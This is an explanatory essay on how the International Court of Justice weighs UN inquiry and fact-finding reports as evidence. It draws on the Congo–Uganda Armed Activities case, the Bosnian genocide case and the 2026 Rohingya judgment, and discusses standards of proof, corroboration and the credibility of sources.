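# How international courts weigh UN commission of inquiry reports as evidence

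## UN inquiry reports and the courts asked to rely on them

A United Nations commission of inquiry is a temporary group of investigators who report on alleged atrocities or other human rights violations but cannot issue judgments. They usually report what they have "reasonable grounds to believe", which is a fairly modest degree of certainty. Some of these reports later reach the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, when one state sues another over the same events and offers the report as evidence. On the gravest charges, the ICJ's judges must be "fully convinced", so they have to decide how far to rely on a report written to a lower standard of proof.

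The hardest test of this so far has been the case over the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Army operations in 2017 drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh, and in 2018 a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council published findings reached on reasonable grounds (UN News, 2026). The next year The Gambia, a small West African state, sued Myanmar at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide and not to commit it. The Gambia had suffered no injury of its own. *Recent developments in reliance upon third-party fact-finding* (Becker, 2025) points out that states in this position may lack first-hand information and can end up taking most of their facts from an inquiry report. There was also no earlier ruling on the events by an international criminal tribunal, whereas one had ruled on the 1995 massacre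 at Srebrenica before the ICJ decided the Bosnian genocide case. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) therefore put the mission at the "gravitational centre" of the argument over evidence. On 19 November 2026 the Court held Myanmar responsible. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026) notes that this was the first time it had found a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

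### Who writes the reports

UN inquiries go by several names ("commission of inquiry", "fact-finding mission", "independent investigation") but mostly do the same job. Becker calls them all inquiry bodies. The standard description, in *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015) from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), is that they are temporary bodies, not courts, that investigate alleged violations of human rights law, the laws of war or international criminal law and recommend how to respond.

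Several UN authorities can create a commission of inquiry. The Security Council set up a commission of experts on the former Yugoslavia in 1992. The Human Rights Council created the inquiries on Libya and Syria in 2011, and the Secretary-General created those on Timor-Leste in 2006 and Guinea in 2009. The General Assembly and the High Commissioner for Human Rights have also created inquiries. The Human Rights Council set up the inquiries that produced most of the reports that matter for recent ICJ cases. Its mandate under its founding resolution is to address violations and to "respond promptly to human rights emergencies", and the International Peace Institute (2017) finds it is generally accepted that this includes setting up inquiries.

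Whoever creates a commission of inquiry also sets its mandate and deadline, and both affect the report. The 2006 commission on Lebanon had a mandate to investigate only Israel's actions. Its members decided that they could not extend it to Hezbollah's conduct in Israel, so readers can infer nothing from their silence on that subject. The 2011 commission on Côte d'Ivoire had about six weeks to investigate and write.

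An inquiry body's main purpose is to inform the action of the UN organ that created it, according to a companion paper by the International Peace Institute (2017). This largely explains the modest standard of proof. A council that must decide whether to condemn a government, extend an investigation or call for prosecutions needs a credible account soon, and can change its response later. A final judgment of the ICJ, by contrast, binds the states before it and cannot be appealed.

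UN commissions of inquiry have generally not named individual perpetrators in public. By OHCHR's count in 2015, only the Guinea and Timor-Leste commissions had done so. The others gave a confidential list of names to the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner. The Darfur commission explained that it withheld names because suspects had rights to due process, witnesses needed protection, and it had no investigative or prosecutorial powers itself.

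Three other kinds of UN source turn up in the same case files, and people confuse them with inquiry bodies:

- A special rapporteur is a single independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to follow one country or one theme. OHCHR holds rapporteurs to the same standards of method as inquiry bodies, but they usually work with far fewer staff.
- An expert panel typically monitors compliance with Security Council sanctions, so its members may know more about arms shipments or smuggled minerals than about interviewing survivors. Some panels only advise. The Secretary-General's 2010 panel on Sri Lanka was one of these.
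- An evidence-collecting mechanism gathers and preserves material for courts to use.

The newest kind of body is the investigative mechanism, such as the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). The IIMM's *ICJ* page lists what it gave both sides in the Rohingya case: nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements, notes of meetings with two military defectors and a sworn statement by the IIMM's head. This was a small, selected part of its collection. The IIMM shares information only if the person who provided it consents and its staff judge that nobody will come to harm. An inquiry body such as a fact-finding mission, by contrast, publishes its conclusions and generally keeps its interview records to itself.

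### How the ICJ takes evidence

The ICJ has no investigators, but its judges have wide formal powers to look into facts. They can visit a site, question the parties, ask governments and international organisations for information, appoint experts or order an inquiry. Devaney (2014), in *The Law and Practice of Fact-Finding before the International Court of Justice*, found that the Court had never used these powers to any meaningful extent. It relies instead on the evidence the parties bring. Devaney attributes this partly to limited resources but mainly to a habit of deference to sovereign states, and argues that the approach fails both when the facts are abundant or technical and when there is hardly any evidence because one side has stayed away. The parties still supplied the witnesses at the January 2026 hearings in the Rohingya case, where The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert,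 and Myanmar called one witness.

Because the ICJ depends on the parties in this way, it has good reason to be permissive about what they may file. Many national courts exclude whole classes of evidence, such as second-hand accounts, but the ICJ has very few rules of that sort. It will consider UN reports, reports by non-governmental organisations (NGOs), press articles and the judgments of other courts, provided that a party submits them properly and on time. Lawyers call whether a court may consider an item at all its *admissibility*, and how much the item counts towards proof its *evidential weight*. Before the ICJ, almost the whole argument is about weight. For example, Courthouse News reported that Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, told the judges in January 2026 that an NGO report cited for a fact does not necessarily support that fact, "much less" prove it. Becker describes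 the Court as placing items along a continuum of value, which leaves the judges a great deal of discretion over any one report or paragraph.

The *burden of proof* normally falls on the party that asserts a fact. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* starts from the Court's statement in the Bosnian case that the "applicant must establish its case". The Gambia therefore had to prove the killings and the intent behind them, and Myanmar had to prove any facts it put forward in its own defence. The rule is not absolute, because the Court expects a respondent to co-operate by producing relevant evidence it holds. This matters a good deal when the events took place on the respondent's territory and it controls who may go there.

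### How sure is sure enough

The *standard of proof* is how sure a decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. If the evidence falls short of that standard, the party with the burden of proof loses.

An inquiry body has reasonable grounds to believe that an event happened if it holds reliable, corroborated information that would lead a reasonable person to believe it did. Information is corroborated when a second, independent source supports it; two newspapers that quote the same refugee count as one source. The test is meant to be objective, so a commissioner's private conviction is neither enough nor necessary. Investigators can properly meet the test without ruling out every other explanation of the same facts.

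The main standards, from the least strict to the strictest, are these:

| Standard | How sure the decision-maker must be | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable, corroborated information would lead a reasonable person to believe it | Most UN inquiry bodies; the International Criminal Court when it issues an arrest warrant |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Civil courts in common-law countries such as England |
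| Convincing evidence | Clearly persuaded; a bare likelihood is not enough | The ICJ, for example on the use of force or on whether a state is answerable for certain conduct |
| Fully conclusive evidence | "Fully convinced" | The ICJ, for genocide and other charges of exceptional gravity |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | International criminal courts, to convict a person |

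The Court's practice is less consistent than the table suggests. In *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, Bills (2025) reviewed the Court's judgments and found no single standard for all cases and little explanation of why some cases get a stricter test than others. The wording varies even among disputes about the use of force, where Bills identifies the standard as "clear and convincing" evidence in *Nicaragua*, "conclusive" evidence in *Oil Platforms* and "convincing" evidence in *Armed Activities*. In boundary disputes, the judges often come closer to choosing the most plausible of the proposed lines. The strictest standard goes back to the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines that damaged British warships off Albania, in which the Court spoke of charges of exceptional gravity.

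Bills attributes the pattern to the Court's sensitivity to the states that appear before it, arguing that the judges are cautious when a finding would badly damage a state's reputation or affect its sovereignty, and more pragmatic when less is at stake. This may well be right, but many of the same cases also fit a simpler explanation, that graver accusations require stronger proof, whoever the accused is. The judgments seldom give enough reasons to distinguish between the two explanations.

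The standard of proof can also change within a single case. In the Bosnian judgment, the Court required fully conclusive evidence that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Whether a report is sufficient evidence therefore depends on which claim it is meant to support.

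It isn't clear that the two strictest standards in the table differ, because it is hard to describe evidence that would leave a judge fully convinced and still in reasonable doubt. Aksenova and Bergsmo stress that criminal trials deal strictly with individual guilt, while fact-finding missions have other and more varied aims. The ICJ does not try individuals either, but Myanmar argued in 2026 that the court's test for genocide is in effect the criminal one, and The Gambia accepted in principle that a higher standard than usual applied.

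A court applies its standard of proof to each fact it has to decide, considering all the evidence together, rather than to each document separately. A report based on a lower standard can therefore still help prove a fact to a higher one.

### Evidence, findings and legal conclusions

It also matters which part of the report a party relies on. According to OHCHR, members of an inquiry body establish facts, assess them against the law, reach conclusions about violations and sometimes about who committed them, and then make recommendations. The report therefore contains three different kinds of material: factual findings, legal conclusions and recommendations.

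Myanmar's soldiers attacked the Rohingya village of Min Gyi in August 2017. A survivor's account of that day, or a satellite image of the burnt houses, is raw evidence. When investigators weigh the accounts and images and conclude that soldiers killed villagers there, they make a finding of fact. A statement that the killings were a crime against humanity, or part of a genocide, is a legal conclusion.

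Judges can examine raw evidence for themselves if they have it, but often they don't, because inquiry bodies promise confidentiality to the people they interview and publish summaries instead. A finding of fact is the inquiry body's assessment of the evidence, so judges who rely on one need to know how the body reached it. An inquiry body's legal conclusions, however expert, cannot replace the judges' own decision about what the law means and whether the facts satisfy it.

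The line between fact and law is hard to draw in genocide cases. The Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, as such. A general's intent is a question of fact, but investigators can rarely observe it and mostly have to infer it from what the troops did. The Myanmar mission wrote that "the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent are present". This is partly a finding about events and partly a judgment about their legal significance, but it is not a verdict. A court could accept everything the mission found about burnt villages and dead civilians and still not infer genocidal intent.

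## Checking who made a report and how: Armed Activities

Judges check who wrote a report and how they got their information before deciding what it proves. The ICJ explained how it does this in Armed Activities, a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. Ugandan troops fought in Congo from August 1998 and did not fully withdraw until June 2003. The DRC sued in 1999, accusing Uganda of invading, killing civilians and plundering gold, diamonds and other resources. In December 2005, sixteen of the court's seventeen judges found that Uganda had unlawfully used force (ICJ 2005). The court did not set compensation until 2022.

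When the ICJ decided *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* in 2005, no criminal tribunal had yet ruled on the events, so the judges had to work from a large body of documents, including UN resolutions and reports, NGO reports, press articles, books and official white papers from both governments. They undertook to identify the documents they relied on, weigh each one themselves and explain what they set aside. They would decide only the facts they needed to answer the claims, and would not rule on every incident of atrocity or looting.

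### The criteria

The judges announced in advance how they would sort the material:

- They would treat with caution anything that a party had prepared specially for the case, and anything that came from a single source.
- They would prefer contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge.
- They would pay particular attention to reliable evidence in which someone acknowledged facts that hurt the state he represented. Lawyers call this a *statement against interest*, and courts tend to believe it because officials have little reason to invent facts that damage their own side.
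- They would give weight to evidence whose accuracy no impartial person had challenged, even before the lawsuit.
- They would give special attention to evidence from people directly involved whom experienced judges had cross-examined.

All of these affect how much weight the evidence receives, and two years later the Court condensed them into a three-factor test of an item's source, the process that produced it and its character.

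The Kitona allegation illustrates the criteria. The DRC claimed that on 4 August 1998 Ugandan soldiers took part in an airborne assault on Kitona, a military base some 1,800 km from Uganda's border, as the first step in a march on the capital. It cited testimony from captured Ugandan soldiers but never produced any. It did file an interview with an airline pilot, but the interview was unsigned, and a legal adviser from one of the DRC's own military security services had conducted it more than three years after the event. The judges did not consider the setting "conducive to impartiality".

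A second pilot had made a statement much sooner, within about ten weeks of the assault, but nobody explained how or in what circumstances he had given it. The press articles relied on a single news agency or an interested source, or gave no source, and they disagreed about how many Ugandans had been there. In a September 1998 letter to the Security Council, the DRC itself had attributed the operation to 800 Rwandan soldiers, and a UN special rapporteur had also written of Rwandan troops in February 1999. The judges held that the DRC had not proved that Uganda took part.

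The judges also discounted evidence from Uganda. Its army chief of staff swore in an affidavit that the DRC held no Ugandan prisoners of war, but Uganda had obtained the affidavit for the case, and the judges treated it with "great reserve". To show that it had acted in self-defence, Uganda relied heavily on an internal military intelligence document about Sudanese support for its enemies. The document was undated and unsigned, and the judges would not rely on it.

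### The Porter Commission

The evidence that best met these criteria came from Uganda's own inquiry. In 2001 a UN expert panel accused Ugandan officers of plundering Congo, and in May of that year Uganda's government set up a judicial commission to investigate. According to Uganda's account, which the United Nations (2002) circulated, the chairman was Justice Porter from the United Kingdom, sitting with Justice Berko of Ghana and John Rwambuya, a retired Ugandan official of the UN. Witnesses testified on oath. The ICJ's *Volume IV* of annexes to the pleadings includes the transcript for 23 July 2001, when General James Kazini, who had commanded the Ugandan forces in Congo, was sworn in.

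The commission's evidence went against the government that had created it, which made it more believable than a government's investigation of its own army would normally be. Judges had cross-examined the witnesses, and senior officers had admitted damaging facts. Nobody had challenged the report's credibility since its publication, and both states accepted it. According to Mugisa (2003), in *Congo Report Released*, the Ugandan government ordered further investigations of Kazini, by then the army commander, and other senior figures when it released the report in May 2003. The commission had cleared President Museveni.

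Kazini's testimony badly damaged Uganda's defence. Uganda told the ICJ that its troops were in Congo with the DRC's consent until 11 September 1998 and acted in self-defence from then on. But Kazini had told the commission that a special operation, "Safe Haven", started with the capture of the town of Beni on 7 August. He said its aim was to "crush the bandits together with their FAC [Congolese army] allies". The DRC's consent could not have covered an attack on its own army. The ICJ accepted his date for the start of the operation and concluded that Uganda itself had not regarded the August fighting as part of any agreed border patrol.

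The judges also gave weight to a Ugandan lieutenant colonel's account of the advance on the town of Watsa. He wrote it in May 2001, almost three years after the advance, but it was detailed, specific and a statement against interest. Strength on one criterion could evidently make up for weakness on another. The sources dated the fall of Watsa to between 24 and 29 August, and the judges left that small uncertainty unresolved because nobody doubted that Ugandan troops had taken the town.

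On looting, the commissioners had found that Kazini knew his men were smuggling and robbing civilians. They also found that he was an "active supporter" of a diamond-smuggling business called Victoria, and that he had sent orders against misconduct mainly to protect himself. From this, the judges concluded that Ugandan soldiers and officers, up to the highest ranks, had taken part in plunder and that the military authorities had done nothing to stop it.

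The judges did not find that plunder was government policy. According to Uganda, the Porter Commission had not found this either. The usual reason for trusting the commission does not apply here, because a finding that clears the government that appointed the commissioners is not an admission. The judges did not have to resolve this problem. The DRC had the burden of proof, so they only had to say that it had produced no credible evidence of such a policy.

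### What the UN reports proved

The UN documents in the case came from several sources. The Secretary-General reported regularly on MONUC, the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo, and in 2004 MONUC produced a special report on Ituri, a north-eastern district that Uganda had occupied. A special rapporteur covered human rights in the country. A mission from several UN agencies visited Kisangani, a city where the Ugandan and Rwandan armies had fought, and the expert panel reported on natural resources. None of these was an inquiry body like the later Myanmar mission.

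The judges decided to consider UN documents so far as these had probative value and were "corroborated, if necessary, by other credible sources". The judges never explained when corroboration would be necessary, so the best guide is how they treated the documents in the case.

| What the ICJ found against Ugandan forces | UN documents it cited | Other support it named |
|---|---|---|
| Killing and torture of civilians, destruction of villages | Two special rapporteur reports, a Secretary-General's report, a Security Council resolution, MONUC's Ituri report | None |
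| Failure to protect civilians in combat | The inter-agency report on Kisangani, MONUC's Ituri report | None |
| Incitement of ethnic conflict in Ituri | Special rapporteur reports, a Secretary-General's report, MONUC's Ituri report | A 2003 report by the NGO Human Rights Watch |
| Training of child soldiers | Two Secretary-General's reports, MONUC's Ituri report | None |
| Looting of natural resources | Expert panel reports | The Porter Commission |

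For three of the five findings, the judges named no support from outside the UN. On the killings, they quoted, among other passages, a rapporteur's account of massacres at Beni in November 1999 and MONUC's account of the destruction of "hundreds of localities". They said "the coincidence of reports from credible sources" was enough to convince them that Ugandan troops had committed massive human rights violations. On combat, they cited one document for Kisangani, where the inter-agency mission counted more than 760 dead civilians after six days of shelling, and another for the town of Bunia.

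The judges did not discuss whether these reports drew on the same informants. As Becker has pointed out, they also did not ask how each report was made, although their own criteria strongly emphasize process.

Uganda had raised this objection, arguing that MONUC was not equipped for legal investigations and that its staff had had serious trouble reaching Ituri, both before and after an international force arrived in June 2003. The judges did not reply directly in their reasoning on the atrocities. James Kateka, an additional judge chosen by Uganda for this case, took up the point in his dissent. He argued that accusations this serious called for a higher standard of proof, and that people writing UN reports sometimes had no access to the country and ended up speculating. He also criticised the rapporteurs because some governments had ignored their reports as biased. That argument is weak,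 since a government's refusal to accept criticism is poor evidence that the criticism is wrong. But the objection about access was good and deserved an answer.

### When the judges set a UN report aside

The DRC also claimed that Uganda had created and controlled the Congo Liberation Movement (MLC), a rebel group led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. Its evidence included a September 2000 report by the Secretary-General on MONUC. The ICJ declined to rely on the relevant passages, explaining in brackets that these were passages "where reliance on second-hand reports is acknowledged". It also set aside a Human Rights Watch report, a report by the International Crisis Group (a research organisation that studies conflicts) and several press items. It found that some of the material was uncorroborated, second-hand or partisan, and that some did not address the point the DRC wanted to prove. Uganda admitted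 training and arming the group, but Bemba had insisted in 1999 that he was in control of the campaign. The judges found no probative evidence that Uganda controlled the MLC.

Yet they accepted another report in the same series, dated five months later, as evidence that the Ugandan army was in effective control of Bunia. MONUC's own military observers had supplied this information, and it was consistent with a letter in which Kazini appointed a governor for the surrounding province and with material from the Porter Commission. Both reports came from the Secretary-General, so his standing cannot explain the difference. The difference lay in how the information in each passage was obtained and whether other evidence supported it.

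The judges were not entirely consistent about this. They quoted with approval MONUC's account of the fighting in Bunia in March 2003, in which stray bullets "reportedly" killed several civilians. "Reportedly" normally means that the writer is passing on what other people said. The judges did not explain why they accepted this, but perhaps they were less strict because so many documents described Ugandan troops endangering civilians, while no solid evidence linked Uganda to the MLC's decisions.

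The September 2000 report stated openly that it used second-hand information, which gave the judges a reason to disregard it. They might have accepted a vaguer report, and this gives drafters an incentive to be less open about their sources. But when a report marks its sources passage by passage, judges can keep the first-hand parts even if they discard the rest, and an opposing lawyer will look for the weak parts anyway.

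UN reports also helped the DRC less in proving Uganda's intent than in proving what its soldiers had done. The DRC argued that the atrocities amounted to a deliberate policy of terror, and pointed to the near-total impunity of the soldiers and officers responsible. The judges accepted that Uganda's army had committed atrocities on a large scale but found no specific evidence of a policy behind them. They rejected the claim that Uganda had a policy of plunder for much the same reason.

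### Did the Court hand over its fact-finding?

Becker quotes a critic who accused the Court of the "total delegation" of its responsibility to find facts. This criticism is fairer for some parts of the judgment than for others.

The charge is hard to sustain on the invasion, because the Porter Commission supplied much of the raw evidence but the judges assessed it for themselves. They worked through the disputed towns one at a time and cited Kazini's testimony by transcript page. They refused to find that Ugandan troops had taken Kindu, because Uganda had denied it in detail, the DRC had not replied at the hearings, and Kindu was not on the list of captured places that the Ugandan army had given the commission. They also did not rely on either side's sketch-maps of the troop deployments.

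The critic has a much stronger case on looting. The reasoning in that part of the judgment is largely a summary of the commissioners' conclusions, followed by a list of paragraphs in their report. The judges even adopted the commissioners' view of Kazini's motives, which is an inference from evidence. They did decide the legal question themselves. Uganda argued that the looters had acted privately and against orders, and the judges replied that a state is responsible for everything its soldiers do, whether or not they are following orders. So "total" goes too far, but the Court did delegate most of the fact-finding on looting.

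The UN expert panel's contribution is less clear. The Porter commissioners thought the panel's methods were likely to yield "hearsay, biased or pure gossip". In his dissent, Kateka gave the example of the panel reporting that, according to some sources, the presidents of Rwanda and Uganda held shares in a bank, and then adding that this was not so. The ICJ nevertheless listed the panel's reports alongside the Porter report as sufficient evidence of looting, "to the extent that they have later proved to be probative". Becker finds it unclear whether the judges believed the panel in its own right or used it only to support the commission. The second reading seems more likely, because every passage they cited for their specific findings on looting came from the Porter report.

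The two sources were not fully independent either, since by Uganda's account the commission and the panel had co-operated over source material. Still, Uganda is unlikely to have set up the commission without the panel's accusations, so the panel's report, though weak evidence itself, led to much stronger evidence.

Becker also suggests that the Court built its criteria around the Porter Commission and so set a benchmark that few other bodies could meet. The judgment supports him on cross-examination. Immediately after praising evidence from witnesses cross-examined by skilled judges, the Court remarked that the commission "gathered evidence in this manner". However, the rule about admissions was older, and the Court took it from its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The Court also did not treat cross-examination as a minimum requirement. If it had, it would have had to reject the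 UN reports and the findings on killings and child soldiers that relied on them.

In practice, then, cross-examination added to a source's weight but was not required. This is somewhat reassuring for UN investigators, who usually cannot summon generals and question them under oath. They can still reach witnesses early, record who saw what, and work for a purpose other than a lawsuit.

### Fixing the damages in 2022

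The two states failed to agree on compensation, so the case returned to the ICJ. By then some 20 years had passed since the conflict, and much of the evidence was lost or inaccessible. The DRC's final claims totalled about $11.35 billion, half of it for harm to the national economy as a whole. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), the Court awarded $325 million, less than 3% of that sum. Uganda was to pay it in five yearly instalments of $65 million, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

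The figure was low even though the judges held that proving how much a state owes takes less evidence than proving that it is responsible. They drew on the practice of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal that had settled damages after the war between those two countries. The Commission had required clear and convincing evidence that damage had occurred but accepted less rigorous proof of the amount, because otherwise hardly anyone would have received anything.

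Uganda wanted the DRC to tie each loss to a particular person or building, at a particular place and time. The judges refused to require this for injuries on such a large scale. Because Uganda had occupied Ituri, they reversed the burden of proof for that district, so Uganda had to show that a given injury there did not result from its failure to keep order. The DRC still had the burden of proof for injuries elsewhere.

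The DRC's own evidence was mostly too thin for precise sums, so the judges turned to investigative reports, especially those from UN bodies. They went back to the UN documents and the Porter report they had used in 2005, which recorded "a considerable number of incidents". In 2005 this material had supported a general conclusion, and the judges had expressly declined to rule on individual incidents. Now it helped them set an amount, although no court had examined the incidents one by one. This is easier to defend for a rough total than for any single claim, since some mistakes will cancel out, but omissions will not cancel out if all the investigators missed the same places.

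The judges also took account of a newer document, OHCHR's 2010 *Mapping Report*, which catalogues the most serious violations in Congo between March 1993 and June 2003. The report includes incidents on "reasonable suspicion", which is if anything a looser test than reasonable grounds to believe. In their general discussion of proof, the judges did not mention this standard or formally give the report less weight because of it. They asked whether more than one source supported a given finding, and accepted reasonable estimates within the range the evidence allowed.

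The Court also appointed four experts of its own, using investigative powers that Devaney had found it mostly leaves unused. The judges treated the experts' reports like the rest of the evidence and used them where they thought them relevant. Critics objected that the experts had worked from secondary data and had interviewed no witnesses. Because the Court had appointed them, the experts were independent of both parties, but their reports still depended on the quality of that data.

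Loss of life was the largest item in the claim for harm to people. The DRC sought compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths and relied on surveys of *excess mortality*, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without a war. Such surveys can show that a war was deadly, but they do not alone show which army or other cause was responsible for a given death. The judges found that neither the UN reports nor the experts gave a firm number, and they settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000 deaths for which Uganda owed reparation.

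The judges then awarded a *global sum*, a single figure for a whole category of harm. The ICJ regards this as an exceptional remedy, for cases where the evidence leaves no doubt that an unlawful act caused real injury but does not allow a precise measure of it. The judges noted that bodies that accept weaker proof in mass claims have also reduced their awards to allow for the uncertainty. Because the DRC had mainly reports and estimates to offer, it could recover something for deaths that it could not document individually, but much less than it might have received with better records.

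This flexible approach had limits. Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*, a law firm's summary of the judgment, records that the claim for deforestation failed because the evidence did not allow an estimate "even on an approximate basis". The claim for damage to the economy as a whole failed because the DRC had not shown a sufficient causal link between that damage and Uganda's conduct.

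## Judging independence, care and timing: the Bosnian and Croatian genocide cases

Bosnia and Herzegovina sued what is now Serbia at the International Court of Justice in 1993, under the Genocide Convention. The war was a year old, and Bosnian Serb forces, with money and weapons from the government in Belgrade, were driving Muslims out of much of the country. By the time the court gave judgment in February 2007, the two sides had filed UN reports and resolutions, records of criminal trials, NGO publications, press articles and books. The International Court of Justice (2007) said that a report's value as evidence depends, "among other things", on its source, the process that produced it and its quality or character.

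The judges considered whether the source was partisan or neutral, the process that produced the information, and the quality or character of the item itself. They gave an anonymous press report as an example of a weak process and the product of "a careful court or court-like process" as an example of a strong one. An item counts for more if it is a statement against interest or if both sides agree on it. The judges did not rank the three factors or explain what to do when they conflict.

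The judges applied the test quite strictly to one of Bosnia's weaker claims, that Serb forces had used sexual violence against men to prevent births among Muslims. Bosnia cited a *Le Monde* article about a study by the World Health Organization and the European Union. The article also gave an NGO president's figure of about 5,000 male victims. The judges objected to the process behind this evidence and did not call any of the sources biased. They said that the newspaper was a secondary source, that the study's results were preliminary and that nothing indicated how the NGO had arrived at its figure.

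### Findings from criminal trials

Findings from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) best met this test. The Security Council created the ICTY in 1993 to try individuals for crimes in the wars that followed Yugoslavia's break-up. Defendants had lawyers, could question the witnesses against them and saw the prosecution's material in advance, including anything that helped their defence. The ICTY could require states to help produce evidence. Trials lasted months or years, the judges gave written reasons, and both sides could appeal. The International Court of Justice therefore treated the ICTY's findings of fact at trial as "highly persuasive" unless they had been overturned on appeal. It also gave "due weight" to the ICTY's assessment of those facts, including whether anyone had intended genocide.

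The ICJ gave no weight to indictments, which contain only one party's allegations, or to arrest warrants, which ICTY judges issued on reasonable grounds to believe that the accused had committed the crimes. It also gave no weight to refusals to acquit halfway through a trial. In August 2005, for example, an ICTY chamber refused to dismiss a genocide charge against the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik. A year later, after hearing all the evidence, it acquitted him of genocide because the prosecution had not proved the intent. The ICJ did give "a certain weight" to judgments that followed a guilty plea.

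One of the ICJ judges' objections to early ICTY rulings, such as warrants, was that they were not definitive. The judges had no equivalent objection to a finished report, even from an inquiry body that, like an ICTY judge issuing a warrant, relied on reasonable grounds. They went on to use many UN reports that no defendant had had a chance to test.

Serbia's change of position made it easier for the judges to defer to the ICTY. In its written pleadings, Serbia had attacked the ICTY's neutrality and procedures. By the hearings, it was relying on the ICTY's judgments itself, pointing out that they had found genocide only at Srebrenica. Both sides now had reasons to want the judges to follow the ICTY, at least in part.

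The ICJ did not defer to the ICTY on every question of law. Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the acts of the Bosnian Serb army, relying on an ICTY ruling that a state's "overall control" of an armed group is enough. The ICJ rejected that test and required either Serbian instructions or "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. It reasoned that the ICTY tries individuals and does not normally have to decide when a state is responsible. The ICTY's authority was greatest on the facts it had to establish to convict or acquit.

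### Reports written during the war

The Security Council's Commission of Experts, created in 1992, issued an interim report in February 1993 and its final report in 1994, while the war was still going on. The judges cited its work on attacks on villages, conditions in detention camps and death tolls. Where the ICTY had made findings about the same places, the judges cited those findings alongside the Commission's account, and the figures often differed widely.

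| Place | What the Commission of Experts reported | What the ICTY later established |
|---|---|---|
| Sarajevo, under siege | Nearly 10,000 people killed or missing | At least hundreds of civilians killed and thousands injured, in the period covered by one indictment |
| Kozarac and nearby villages | At least 2,000 dead by survivors' reckoning; possibly 5,000 according to some witnesses | At least 80 Muslim civilians killed when Bosnian Serb soldiers and police entered the villages |
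| Omarska camp | 1,000 to 3,000 killings, from seven witness statements | At least 94 dead in one judgment; more than 100 in late July 1992 alone in another |
| Sušica camp | 3,000 killings witnessed by one former guard | The commander pleaded guilty to nine murders |
| Luka camp, Brčko | More than 2,000 killings in one week, by one witness's estimate | One defendant pleaded guilty to 13 murders, at the camp and the town's police station |

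The two columns measure different things, and neither gives a reliable total. The figures on the right are minimums, because the ICTY chambers counted only deaths that prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt, and a guilty plea covers only the defendant's own crimes. The Commission often recorded survivors' estimates, sometimes from a single person.

Serbia disputed particular incidents, numbers and motives, but never denied that killings of Bosnian Muslims had taken place. The judges found "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings across the country. They did not need to determine the total number of deaths, and expressly left it open. The Commission's reports therefore helped to prove something the parties largely agreed on, and the case is a poor guide to how the judges would have treated the reports if Serbia had denied the killings altogether.

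The judges did not always check carefully whether one source corroborated another, but they did on forced pregnancy. Bosnia cited the Commission's account of a captive whose rapists told her that she would bear a Serb boy. It also cited a 1996 ICTY ruling, made when reviewing an indictment, that the aim of many rapes seemed to be "enforced impregnation". The judges checked the ruling's footnote and found that the ICTY had relied on the testimony of one outside adviser and on the same incident in the Commission's report, so the ruling added much less than it appeared to. The judges held that Bosnia had not proved a policy of forced pregnancy.

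The judges were less careful about Luka camp. They treated the discovery of a mass grave nearby as corroborating the Commission's witnesses, although one of the two sources they cited for the grave was the Commission's own report. For beatings at a prison in Foča, they noted that the Commission had taken its information from the NGO Helsinki Watch, but did not discuss how that affected its value as evidence. In Zvornik, where Bosnia alleged a massacre in the hospital, Serbia objected that all three of Bosnia's sources came from a single witness. The judges recorded the objection and added that the ICTY's prosecutors had never charged anyone with the massacre, but said nothing further about it.

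### The Fall of Srebrenica

The UN report that most impressed the judges, *The Fall of Srebrenica*, came out in November 1999, more than four years after the events it described. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town the Security Council had declared a "safe area", and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. The report was Secretary-General Kofi Annan's response to the General Assembly's later request for a full account.

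Annan's staff had searched the UN's archives and, exceptionally, published information from its classified files. They reconstructed the attack mainly from reports that Dutch peacekeepers and UN military observers had filed at the time, and also used the Dutch government's October 1995 debriefing of its soldiers. To check what others had written since, they interviewed people who had been in Srebrenica or higher up the UN chain of command. The ICJ quoted the description of these methods at length and held that the care taken, the comprehensive sources and the independence of those who prepared the report gave it "considerable authority".

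The judges made no comparable statement about the Commission of Experts. The comparison is imperfect, since the Commission had finished its work before the massacre and covered a whole war instead of one town. Still, the praise for *The Fall of Srebrenica* (1999) is hard to reconcile with the preference for contemporaneous evidence that the Court had stated in Armed Activities and repeated in the Bosnian judgment. The date that matters is probably when the information was recorded rather than when it was compiled, and much of the 1999 report was compiled from early records.

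The delay also made evidence available that nobody had in 1995. Survivors began to describe the executions that summer, and satellite photographs later supported their accounts, but the ICTY's investigators could not reach the sites until January 1996. Forensic evidence from the graves then corroborated much of what the survivors had said. An investigator who reported in August 1995 could have warned of possible mass executions, as a UN special rapporteur did, but could hardly have proved them. In the Congo case, by contrast, a 20-year delay mostly meant lost records.

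The 1999 report had weaknesses too. Most interviewees spoke on condition that the authors would not attribute statements to them, and the authors withheld some sources to protect the ICTY's investigations. The judges had listed an anonymous press report as an example of poor process, yet they accepted anonymous informants here. The report did have a named and accountable author, a list of people interviewed and a clear account of its methods, so readers could judge those methods even if they could not judge each statement.

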